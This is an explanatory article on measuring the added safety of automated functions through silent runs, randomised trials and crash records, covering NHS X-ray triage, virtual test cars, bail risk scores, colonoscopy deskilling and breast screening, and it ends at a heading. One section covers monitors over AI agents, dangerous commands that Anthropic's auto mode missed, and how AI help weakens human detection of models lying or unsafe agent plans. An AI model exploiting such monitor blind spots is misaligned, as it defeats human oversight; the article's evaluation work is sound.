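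One of the larger silent runs took place at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, part of the NHS, England's public health service. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system there in shadow mode that looks for 124 possible findings on a chest X-ray. The hospitals wanted to use it for triage, moving suspicious X-rays up the queue so that radiologists would report them sooner, and first had to choose which findings should trigger priority.

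The silent part of the study covered 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024. Nobody established which of these patients had cancer. The team assumed that 1%, or 138 patients, did, based on earlier studies and audits. It used an older set of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer to estimate how many cancers the AI would flag.

| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays prioritised | Estimated cancers prioritised, of 138 | Estimated cancer-free X-rays prioritised |
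|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 125 | 1,365 |
| 32 | 21.6% | 132 | 2,855 |
| 41 | 37.9% | 134 | 5,100 |

Going from 18 findings to 32 catches seven more cancers and adds 1,490 false alarms, while going from 32 to 41 catches only two more cancers and adds 2,245 false alarms. A group of clinicians chose 32. The silent run was useful here because it let the hospitals see the likely workload before any patient was affected.

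The study gives much less evidence about cancers that radiologists miss. With the chosen 32 findings, the AI flagged 1,229 of the 1,282 confirmed cancers, or 95.9%. But the team had excluded every cancer for which the original report described no abnormality. The 1,229 cancers therefore belong in the cell for hazards that both human and function catch, and the other 53 in the cell for those that only the human catches. The lower row of the table, for hazards the human misses, is empty, so the 95.9% is not the share of missed cancers that the AI would find. Bramley and colleagues argue that prioritising the excluded cancers would not have changed patients' care, which is reasonable for a tool that only reorders the queue.

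Varying the assumed cancer rate from 0.5% to 2% changed the estimated share of cancer-free X-rays that the AI left unflagged only from 78.7% to 79.9%. But the estimated number of unflagged cancers, which is six at a rate of 1%, would roughly double at 2%. The study also reports that 99.95% of unflagged X-rays would be free of cancer, but at the assumed 1% rate this figure would be 99% even for a tool that flagged nothing.

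Triage adds safety by speeding up some diagnoses but can cause harm by delaying others. If radiologists report the same number of X-rays as before, moving a fifth of them forward makes the rest, including the X-rays showing those six cancers, wait longer. The silent run could not measure either effect because the X-rays stayed in their original order. The study's co-authors included staff of Annalise.ai, which makes the AI, and Sectra, whose platform ran it.

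### A virtual car behind the real one

An X-ray stays the same whatever the AI would have done with it. On the road, if the silent function would have braked when the driver did not, a car under its control would soon have had a different speed and position from the real car. The real car's sensors then no longer show the situation the function would have faced.

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed a method for this called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). A person or an older automated system drives the real car (Wang, 2021, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*), while a virtual automated car runs in parallel. It receives the real car's sensor data but cannot steer or brake that car.

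Suppose the real car continues at 20 m/s while the virtual one brakes at 4 m/s². After two seconds, the virtual car is 8 metres behind the real one and travelling at 12 m/s. If the sensors detect a vehicle 30 metres ahead of the real car, that vehicle is 38 metres ahead of the virtual one. Wang's method converts the measured positions to be relative to the virtual car. It can't add objects that the sensors could have detected only from the virtual car's position, such as a pedestrian hidden from the real car by a van.

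The further the virtual car strays from the real one, the less the recording shows of the virtual car's surroundings. Wang therefore gives each virtual car a limited lifetime and sets how often a new one starts. A virtual car that lasts two seconds stays close to the real one, but the test misses a mistake that takes four seconds to cause a crash.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes how the method then sorts the recordings. The first step compares the two cars' paths and picks out moments when they differ by more than a set distance. Some differences come from sensor errors, so the next step corrects the recorded scene. The final step measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation was and saves the critical cases.

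The correction can use information the car did not have at the time. If an object flickers in and out of the sensor data, later measurements can help show whether it was real. Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021) used such hindsight in *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations* to reduce uncertainty about which objects existed and where they were. They then assessed the virtual car's safety from its time to collision and the sideways distance it had left.

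As in other replays of recorded traffic, the surrounding cars can't react to the virtual car, so it has some collisions that real drivers might have avoided. Weber and colleagues note that someone has to remove these cases by hand. They propose switching the surrounding traffic from recorded paths to behaviour models once the virtual car departs far enough from the real one. The result then depends on driver models again, but only for the other road users and only after the paths diverge.

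Comparing paths also has a blind spot like the one in the checking table. If the driver and the virtual car make the same mistake, their paths match and the comparison misses it. An evaluator of added safety would therefore also need to measure danger along the real car's path, even when the two paths match. This would also identify the moments that matter most, when the driver got into trouble and the virtual car would have avoided it.

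The demonstrations published so far show that the method can find critical situations, but they don't measure how often those situations occur. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) illustrated the method with two simulated cases and one real one in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*. Silent testing is simpler for a function that only perceives. Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes silently testing software that detects lane markings. An evaluator can score each detection against the actual markings without working out where a virtual car would have gone.

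### Late alerts, false alarms and human responses

A correct alert can still come too late. For example, software that processes scans overnight may flag a cancer several hours after the radiologist has signed the report. If 30 of the function's 100 extra catches come after the operator's last chance to act, the largest reduction in harm that alerts could achieve falls from 50% to 35%. To detect this, the evaluator has to log when each alert would have appeared on the operator's screen, as well as whether the function flagged the case.

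False alarms are easy to count in a silent run, but the run doesn't show their effects because nobody has to deal with them. With the 5% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the function raises 4,950 false alerts and 700 correct ones. Only 100 of these 5,650 alerts, about one in 57, concern a hazard that the operator would have missed. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend using silent runs to estimate the volume of alerts before staff receive any, but the volume doesn't show how much time each alert would take or how soon people would start to ignore them. For a function that brakes a car, the silent log also leaves out any crashes that false braking would cause.

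The main thing a silent run can't measure is how operators will respond to the function. They may dismiss a correct alert, follow a wrong one, or search less carefully because they expect the function to help. Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that silent deployment can't determine whether an AI-supported workflow improves outcomes. In the running example, suppose operators acted on 60 of the 100 useful alerts but missed 60 hazards they used to catch. The silent run would still show a possible 50% reduction in harm, but the real reduction would be zero.

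### A monitor over an AI agent's logs

A team could test a monitor for AI agents the same way. Human reviewers would approve or stop each action as usual, while the monitor scored the same actions without showing them its verdicts. Independent experts would then judge which actions were harmful. The main result would be the share of reviewer-approved harmful actions that the monitor flagged in time.

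Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands comes close to this, because the testers decided without help from auto mode. Auto mode caught 88% of the commands that the testers let through and missed the other 110. An evaluator who checked only flagged actions would never have found those 110, but Anthropic knew about them because it had planted them. The experiment does not show how often such commands occur in ordinary work, or whether auto mode would do as well on less obvious ones.

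Agents' logs have a problem similar to the virtual car's drift. If the monitor would have blocked an agent's twelfth action, the rest of the session might have gone differently, because the agent could have stopped, asked for help or tried another way to do the same thing. An evaluator should therefore give the monitor only the log up to each action, and treat what follows its first flag with caution. Counting five flags in one session as five prevented harms could overstate the total by four.

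The monitor's effect also depends on how the team uses it. Reviewers see every action during the silent run, but the team might later show them only the actions the monitor flags. In the running example, reviewers would then never see 300 of the 1,000 hazards, including 200 they would have stopped. Harm would rise from 200 to at least 300, even though the silent run correctly showed that the monitor caught half of what the reviewers missed.

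## Testing people with and without the function

A silent run shows how often a function could have helped. To find out whether it does help, an evaluator has to switch it on for a randomly chosen part of the work and leave it off for the rest. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the function. Any difference in harm too large to be due to chance then comes from the function and from how people respond to it, including the alerts they ignore, the hazards they stop looking for, and the mistakes they make while a false alarm distracts them.

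In the running example, the silent run suggested that alerts could cut harms from 200 to 100. Suppose that in live use, operators heed only 80 of the 100 useful alerts. They also miss 30 hazards they used to catch, and false alarms cause 10 harms. The joint system has 200 − 80 + 30 + 10 = 160 harms, a risk ratio of 0.80. Of these, 120 are unresolved (0.60 of the baseline) and 40 are induced (0.20). The function still adds safety, but it prevents a net 40 harms instead of 100.

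Counting only harms in a trial would give the 200 and the 160 but wouldn't explain the gap. To break the gap down, the evaluator can run the function silently in the group that works without it, as Wang and Baiocchi note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), and then compare matching cases from the two groups.

| Harms per 100,000 cases | Function silent | Function on |
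|---|---|---|
| Hazards that trigger an alert | 100 | 20 |
| Hazards that trigger no alert | 100 | 130 |
| Harmless cases | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

The middle row shows over-reliance, since operators do worse on the hazards where the function gives them no help. But each row shows only a net change. The middle row would look the same if operators had newly missed 50 of those hazards and newly caught 20 others, perhaps because the alerts saved them time elsewhere. A trial, unlike a simulation, can't show which individual harms the function caused, so the 40 induced harms are a minimum.

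### What to randomise

The evaluator can randomise individual cases, the people who handle them, the sites where those people work, or the date each site starts using the function.

| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main source of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Each case | Every operator works both ways, so differences in skill cancel out | Alerts on some cases change how the operator handles the others |
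| Each person | The comparison group never gets used to the function | Colleagues share cases, advice and habits |
| Each site | Staff in the two groups rarely mix | There may be only a few sites, and they may differ a great deal |
| Each site's start date | Every site gets the function in the end | Other things change over the same months |

Randomising by case can also change how operators behave. If they can't tell whether the function is on, the absence of an alert doesn't reassure them, so they keep looking. In ordinary use they would know it was on and might relax, so the trial would understate over-reliance. If they can tell, they may take extra care when it is off.

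In a *crossover* trial, each person works both with and without the function, in random order. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and 477 of them (9.1%) corrected a diagnosis that had been wrong without it. Someone who starts with the AI may carry habits from it into the unaided period. The evaluator can check for this by looking at the first period alone, before the unaided group has used the AI.

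A 2026 trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 individual clinical officers to use the electronic medical record with or without help from a language model. The officers diagnose and treat patients at 16 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool covering 39,849 visits, describes how it checks a clinician's work at points such as diagnosis and treatment. The tool shows green if no action is needed, yellow for advice, and red for something the clinician must review. In the 2026 trial, an officer without the tool could still learn from a colleague at the same clinic who had it, which would make the two groups more alike.

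Randomising whole sites reduces that problem but takes more cases, because cases from the same site or operator tend to have similar outcomes. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 cases per operator, a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles the size of the trial.

Staggered start dates suit an organisation that has already decided to adopt the function everywhere. On any given date, the evaluator compares the sites that have started with those still waiting, which cancels out anything that affects all sites equally, such as a bad flu season. The comparison doesn't cancel out changes that affect only some sites, such as a new manager.

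### Judges shown a risk score

Even a well-randomised trial may not reveal every outcome. When a reviewer stops an AI agent's action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and it also affects bail decisions. A judge's mistake is visible if someone they release is arrested again, but usually not if they demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

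*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that an evaluator can measure how the AI changes the number of mistakes without knowing how many there were to begin with. The table applies this method to the running example. Operators with the function miss 150 hazards. Suppose they also stop 300 more harmless actions than before.

| Actions per 100,000 | Without function | With function | Can the evaluator see it? |
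|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, let through | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Harmless, let through | 98,600 | 98,300 | Yes |
| Harmless, stopped | 400 | 700 | No |
| Hazardous, stopped | 800 | 850 | No |

Because chance assigned the actions, both groups contain the same number of harmless ones, apart from random variation. If 300 fewer harmless actions go through, 300 more must have been among those the reviewer stopped. The evaluator learns the increase without knowing either the 400 or the 700. With w as the cost of a needless stop relative to a miss,

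change in total cost = change in misses − w × change in harmless actions let through

If the 300 extra stops cause the 10 false-alarm harms, w is 1/30. The change is then −50 − (−300/30) = −40, which matches the fall from 200 harms to 160.

The method assumes that every type of case has some chance of landing in either group, and that assignment is random, or as good as random once the evaluator has allowed for the recorded features of each case. It also assumes that the AI affects the outcome only through the human's decision. A judge who told an arrestee about the score could break this assumption, because the arrestee might then behave differently. Seeing the AI's advice in one case must not affect the judge's decisions in others. The method defines a mistake by what would have happened if the arrestee had been released, and ignores whether bail would have prevented the offence.

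Comparing the human with the AI alone is harder because there is no group of cases in which the AI decided by itself. The evaluator knows what the AI would have recommended in every case. But if the AI would have released someone on whom the judge imposed bail, the evaluator does not know what would have happened after that release. The result is therefore a range, which is narrower the more often the human and the AI agree. The comparison can also be made with an AI other than the one the judge used.

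Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this approach to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, a judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history. The interim data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, and a quarter of the arrestees later faced a new criminal charge or arrest. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it. But seeing the recommendation did not make the judge measurably more accurate, either at avoiding needless bail or at spotting people who would offend again.

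The PSA alone and Llama 3, an open language model that the team tested on the same cases, would both have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge. The judge was clearly preferable to the PSA if a needless bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence. At lower weights the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight the team tried. In a preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found that the PSA alone made more mistakes about new violent crime. That result follows partly from arithmetic, because the PSA recommended bail for more than a third of arrestees while only 5% were charged with such a crime.

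The weakest assumption is that cases don't affect each other. A judge who sees the score in every second case can learn which features raise it and use that knowledge in the cases without a score. That would make the two groups more alike and could hide a real effect, good or bad. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier test on this trial found no spillover, but that the test may have been too weak to detect any.

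### How the operator changes

The reliance effect has several parts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on a well-known review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military to distinguish *complacency*, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from *automation bias*, a tendency to adopt that advice without checking it. A driver who stops watching the road because the car will brake is complacent. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a screen without re-examining the scan shows automation bias. Operators can also lose skill, and the loss persists after the function is switched off. *Alert fatigue* reduces reliance, as people who have seen too many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones.

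All of these take time to develop, so a trial's result depends on how long its operators have had the function. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose four separate measurements. The running example can illustrate them if we assume that over-reliance develops gradually and everything else happens at once.

| Operators | Harms per 100,000 cases | What the comparison measures |
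|---|---|---|
| Have never had the function | 200 | – |
| Are using it for the first time | 130 | Immediate effect: −70 |
| Are used to it and have it on | 160 | Habituation effect: +30 |
| Are used to it but have lost it | 260 | Skilling effect: +60 |

The immediate and habituation effects sum to the full effect, −70 + 30 = −40. The last row uses the 260 misses assumed earlier for an operator who has come to rely on the function. This operator no longer spots 60 hazards that they used to catch unaided. With the function on, alerts make up for 30 of those, and the other 30 are the new misses in the trial.

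To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would assign some people to have the function throughout, others never to have it, and the rest to start or stop on staggered dates. On any day, comparing people who have just started with those who never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing people who have just lost it with that same group gives the skilling effect. Splitting people into so many groups makes each comparison less precise, and a two-group trial can measure the full effect with fewer people.

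Randomising by case can greatly overstate the function's benefit. If every operator is used to the function, the cases without it show 260 harms per 100,000 and those with it show 160. The function then seems to prevent 100 harms instead of 40, because operators have become worse at working without it, like the pilot whose hand-flying has faded, which inflates the baseline.

Something like this may have happened in colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had joined a trial of AI for spotting polyps. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

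| Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Without AI, in the 3 months before it arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, in the 3 months after | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, in the 3 months after | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points when compared with unaided detection in the same later period, but to lower it by 3.1 points when compared with the doctors' own earlier rate. Chance could explain either difference, but it probably doesn't explain the 6-point fall in unaided detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Senior author Yuichi Mori suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier trials, in which AI-assisted doctors found more adenomas, may have compared them with doctors who had already become worse through exposure to AI.

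The fall is a before-and-after comparison, so the trial's random assignment does not rule out other causes. The centres did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and freed capacity for other patients. Busier doctors may have worked faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the examinations took. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at first, which could partly be a return to normal after a few lucky months. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

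The doctors may also have looked less hard because they had got used to the AI's help, rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons, but that experience also makes it less likely that they forgot how to find polyps. Attention might recover faster than skill, so the staggered stop dates in Wang and Baiocchi's design could help distinguish the two explanations if the evaluator kept following people after they lost the AI.

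### Cases the AI gets wrong

Only the operator can catch the hazards that a function misses, so an evaluator should score operators on those hazards separately. In the running example, 300 hazards trigger no alert. Operators catch 200 of them (67%) without the function and 170 (57%) with it. The overall catch rate hides this decline because it rises from 80% to 85%.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger decline on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, or worked through steps that Google's Gemini had set out and mostly filled in. The team used the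 most common answer from three raters as the human verdict.

| Human accuracy | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall scores barely moved because the AI's help made people more accurate where it was right, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. This matters for a team that uses human reviewers to catch what its AI monitor misses, because reviewers who have the AI's help make more of the same mistakes as the monitor.

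Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the raters in each condition may account for part of the drop. They also chose questions that models often get wrong, which makes errors more common than they might be in ordinary oversight. They classified each question by the answer the model gave on its own, not by the advice each rater saw, so some raters may have received correct advice on a question counted as a model error, or incorrect advice on one counted as a correct model answer.

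Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians went from 70.8% correct to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%). Those cases differed in more than the citations, since wrong advice that a plausible source can support may be harder to reject even without the citation.

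An evaluator can remove that ambiguity by planting the errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received deliberately biased AI recommendations for written cases. Their diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect. Such a study measures the effect of wrong advice, but to estimate harm, the evaluator also needs to know how often the real function gives wrong advice.

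### How many cases a trial needs

Trials of safety functions have to be large because serious harm is usually rare. For two equal groups with harm rates p₀ and p₁, the standard formula gives the number of cases in each as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In the running example, the rates are 0.0020 and 0.0016, so n is about 176,000 cases per group, which would produce about 352 harms without the function and 282 with it. If the evaluator randomised by operator and the cases were as correlated as in the earlier illustration, n would double to about 352,000.

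A trial sized from the silent run would be too small. About 23,500 cases per group would be enough if the function halved harm, as the silent run suggests. But the true reduction is a fifth, and a trial of that size would have only a 17% chance of detecting it. Someone would then probably conclude that the function did nothing.

The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD, a medical education site, reports that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference. Those figures are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer failures with the AI to two-fifths more, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the similarity between patients of the same clinician. According to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, even though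 treatment failure in the trial was ten times as common as harm in the running example.

Large trials also take time, so a trial that tests only one version of the software may finish after that version is no longer in use. Joshi and colleagues warn that even adaptive trials, which adjust their design as results come in, may not keep up with improvements in AI.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

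*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomised to AI-supported or standard breast screening in the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial's baseline needs careful reading. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

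The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are cancers found after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next round, or within two years. They are a much more direct measure of harm than the number of cancers found on the scans. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse. It showed this, since the upper limit is below 1.20, but it did not show that AI-supported screening was better. By the formula above, confirming a true difference of the size observed would take about 590,000 women per group, roughly eleven times as many as each group had.

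The ratio also doesn't measure what the AI adds to two radiologists, because many of the mammograms in the AI group had only one. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results in which the AI arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Suppose removing the second reader alone had raised interval cancers by 10%. The AI would then have had to reduce them by 20% to produce the observed ratio, since 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. If the second reader made no difference on those mammograms, the AI's own contribution would be a 12% reduction. A third group, with two radiologists and the AI, could have separated these possibilities.

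A screening service that is short of radiologists may be able to use the trial's risk ratio of 0.88, because the trial tested the change it is considering. A hospital cannot use that figure if it plans to keep both readers and buy the AI as an extra safeguard, or if it wants to drop the second reader without using the AI to choose which mammograms need one.

### Stand-in outcomes and planted hazards

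A trial can be smaller if it counts a more common event in place of harm, as aviation does with near-collisions, but the result can mislead. In MASAI, for example, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a significant improvement in what doctors call sensitivity. Together with the interval cancer rates, those percentages imply about 1.4 more cancers found per thousand women screened, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only after the two years, and finding those early could still save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity therefore overstates how much harm the trial has so far shown the AI to prevent.

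In Kenya, clinicians with the AI wrote better records and planned treatment better, but their patients did not measurably benefit. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the better decisions in its headline. These improvements may well be real, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients. But to estimate how much harm better decisions prevent, an evaluator needs to know how often poor decisions lead to harm, and many patients recover whatever the clinician decides. Similarly, in the Polish study, doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

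Planting hazards is another way to make a trial smaller. In the running example, operators miss 20% of hazards without the function and 15% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 900 hazardous cases per group instead of 176,000 ordinary ones. The evaluator also knows where every hazard is, so they can count every one, whether it was missed or stopped. In its study of coding-agent users, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each session.

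But planted hazards measure only part of the effect. The ratio of missed hazards is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, which is lower than the true risk ratio of 0.80 because it omits the 10 harms that false alarms cause in ordinary cases. People may also behave differently when half the cases are dangerous, since over-reliance is most likely where hazards are rare and the function is usually right. To keep hazards rare, the evaluator could hide one in every hundred cases of ordinary work, but planting 900 would then take 90,000 cases per group. The planted hazards must also be as hard to spot as real ones, for both the operator and the function. If they are too obvious, operators will catch them unaided and the function will seem to add nothing.

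## Estimating the effect from crash and incident records

Few organisations can run a trial large enough to count serious harm, but police, insurers and hospitals already hold records of millions of crashes and incidents. These records cover ordinary people using a function for years, so they include reliance effects that a short trial would miss. However, nobody assigned the function at random, so the drivers, cars and roads may differ between the groups being compared for reasons unrelated to the function.

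### What the records leave out

Crash records don't include prevented crashes, so an evaluator can estimate the harm the function prevented only by subtracting the number of crashes that happened with it from the number expected without it.

Calculating the expected number requires exposure data, such as miles driven, which are often missing too. US carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes that happen while a driver-assistance system is on or up to 30 seconds after it turns off. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the total. Tesla's share could be high because its systems are more dangerous than others or because people drive more miles with them, which Lambert believes they do. The reports can't show how much each explanation contributes because NHTSA does not require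 carmakers to submit the miles driven with these systems on.

Many records also don't show whether the function was on. An evaluator may know only that the factory installed it, and some owners switch such features off.

### How easy roads flatter a function

Drivers use many assistance systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Road type is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that affects both whether the function is on and whether a crash happens. The driver can also be a confounder, since careful people may be more likely to buy the function and less likely to crash in any car. The car's age can be another, because newer cars tend to have the function along with other safety improvements. Drivers also choose when to switch the function on. If someone takes over whenever it rains, those risky miles count as manual driving.

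In this invented example, the function cuts crashes by a fifth on every road, the same reduction as in the running example's trial.

| Road | Function on: million miles | Crashes | Manual: million miles | Crashes | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 80 | 64 | 50 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Other roads | 20 | 80 | 50 | 250 | 0.80 |
| All roads | 100 | 144 | 100 | 300 | 0.48 |

Combining the crashes from all roads makes the function seem to prevent 52% of crashes instead of 20%. Even if the function did nothing, the vehicles using it would have 80 + 100 = 180 crashes, and it would seem to prevent 40%.

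The evaluator can correct for this by applying the function's crash rates to the manual road mix. That gives (50 × 0.8) + (50 × 4.0) = 240 crashes, compared with 300, for a risk ratio of 0.80. This correction works because the record includes road type, but an evaluator can't correct for a driver's caution unless the record contains some indication of it.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. If a team turns on a monitor only for its most error-prone AI agents, those agents may still cause more incidents than the rest, even if the monitor prevents half the harm they would otherwise do.

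Adjusting for everything in the record would be a mistake. For example, if drivers follow more closely because they trust their automatic brakes, comparing only drivers who follow at the same distance would remove the extra risk of following closely from the estimate, even though the function caused it.

### Comparing cars, dates and sites

One common design compares equipped cars with unequipped ones. It assumes that the cars and their drivers are otherwise alike, or that the evaluator can adjust for the differences. The comparison counts all of a car's miles, so it doesn't matter when the driver switches the function on. But if the function is on for only a few of those miles, even a large effect during them will look small across the total.

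A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed. If a hospital had 200 harms in the year before it installed a function and 160 in the year after, the risk ratio is 0.80. But organisations often buy safety equipment after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Harms at similar hospitals without the function indicate how much of the fall would have happened without it. If those harms fell from 200 to 180 over the same period, the adjusted risk ratio is 160/180, or 0.89.

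Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting Tesla's application for European approval, gives rates of major collisions in North America. On busier urban streets, the rate with FSD fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, while the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features changed little, from 0.78 to 0.76. Milder weather or lighter traffic would probably have lowered both rates, so neither is a likely explanation. Tesla attributes the drop to better software, which is plausible, but FSD's mileage on those streets also grew more than fivefold, so the 2025 figures may include different drivers and easier routes.

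Staggered introduction works as it does in a trial, except that managers choose the starting dates instead of assigning them at random. They may begin with their best-run hospitals or those with the worst records. The evaluator therefore has to assume that, without the function, harm would have followed the same trend at sites that have it and sites that don't yet. This assumption is more plausible if the trends were similar before the rollout. Sites that started long ago are a poor comparison for new starters, because their operators may still be adapting to the function.

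### Crashes the function cannot affect

*Quasi-induced exposure* uses counts of a second type of crash in place of mileage data. Automatic brakes can stop a car from running into the vehicle ahead, but they shouldn't much affect how often other drivers run into the car from behind, which depends largely on how far the car travels and in what traffic.

| | Car strikes the vehicle ahead | Car is struck from behind |
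|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 60 | 100 |
| Without automatic braking | 120 | 100 |

odds ratio = (60/100) / (120/100) = 0.5

The equipped cars strike others half as often as expected, given how often others strike them. If they had driven twice as far, they would have had 120 striking and 200 struck crashes, and the ratio of actual to expected striking crashes would still be 0.5.

The method fails if the function affects the control crashes. Suppose the automatic brakes sometimes stop the car for no reason, and the number of crashes in which it is struck rises from 100 to 110. The odds ratio falls to 0.45, which makes the function look better. The calculation treats the ten extra crashes as a sign of extra driving, even though the braking caused them.

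It also fails if the two groups of drivers differ in how often they strike others but not in how often others strike them. If cautious people buy the equipped cars, they might have had 100 striking crashes without the brakes instead of 120, and the true ratio would be 0.6.

Underreporting can also distort the result. When automatic braking turns a serious crash into a scrape, the driver may not call the police, so the crash is missing from the data and appears to have been prevented. Even a correct ratio measures the effect only on the crash type under study, not on others such as collisions at junctions.

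### Automatic braking

The largest study of this kind comes from PARTS, a partnership run by the non-profit MITRE in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (MITRE, 2025) combines factory records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 US states. MITRE estimates that automatic braking leads to 49% fewer crashes in which a car strikes the vehicle ahead (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

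| | Striking | Struck |
|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 |
| Without automatic braking | 467,649 | 618,350 |

These raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.42, a reduction of 58%. The estimate dropped to 49% after MITRE adjusted for factors such as driver age, weather, speed limit and model year. The narrow interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't show how much further the estimate might move if police reports also recorded how cautiously people drive.

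One adjustment was for whether the driver was distracted. If automatic braking makes drivers pay less attention, the adjustment would remove part of the reliance effect from the estimate. The error is probably small if police seldom learn that a driver was distracted.

The newest cars are also hard to assess, because hardly any lack the function. MITRE used 2015–2019 cars to estimate the general improvement from one model year to the next, and assumed that it continued at the same pace. Its finding that automatic braking improved, from a 46% reduction in the oldest models to 52% in the newest, depends partly on that assumption.

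A reduction of about half is compatible with drivers of cars and trucks so often already braking when the automatic brakes come on, because most of those events would never have become crashes. Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning, so the 49% reduction is the combined effect of both. That figure doesn't include any benefit from slower impacts, such as the Cadillac's at 10.6 mph. A later MITRE analysis found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, which is consistent with the brakes also making some remaining crashes milder.

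### Partial automation

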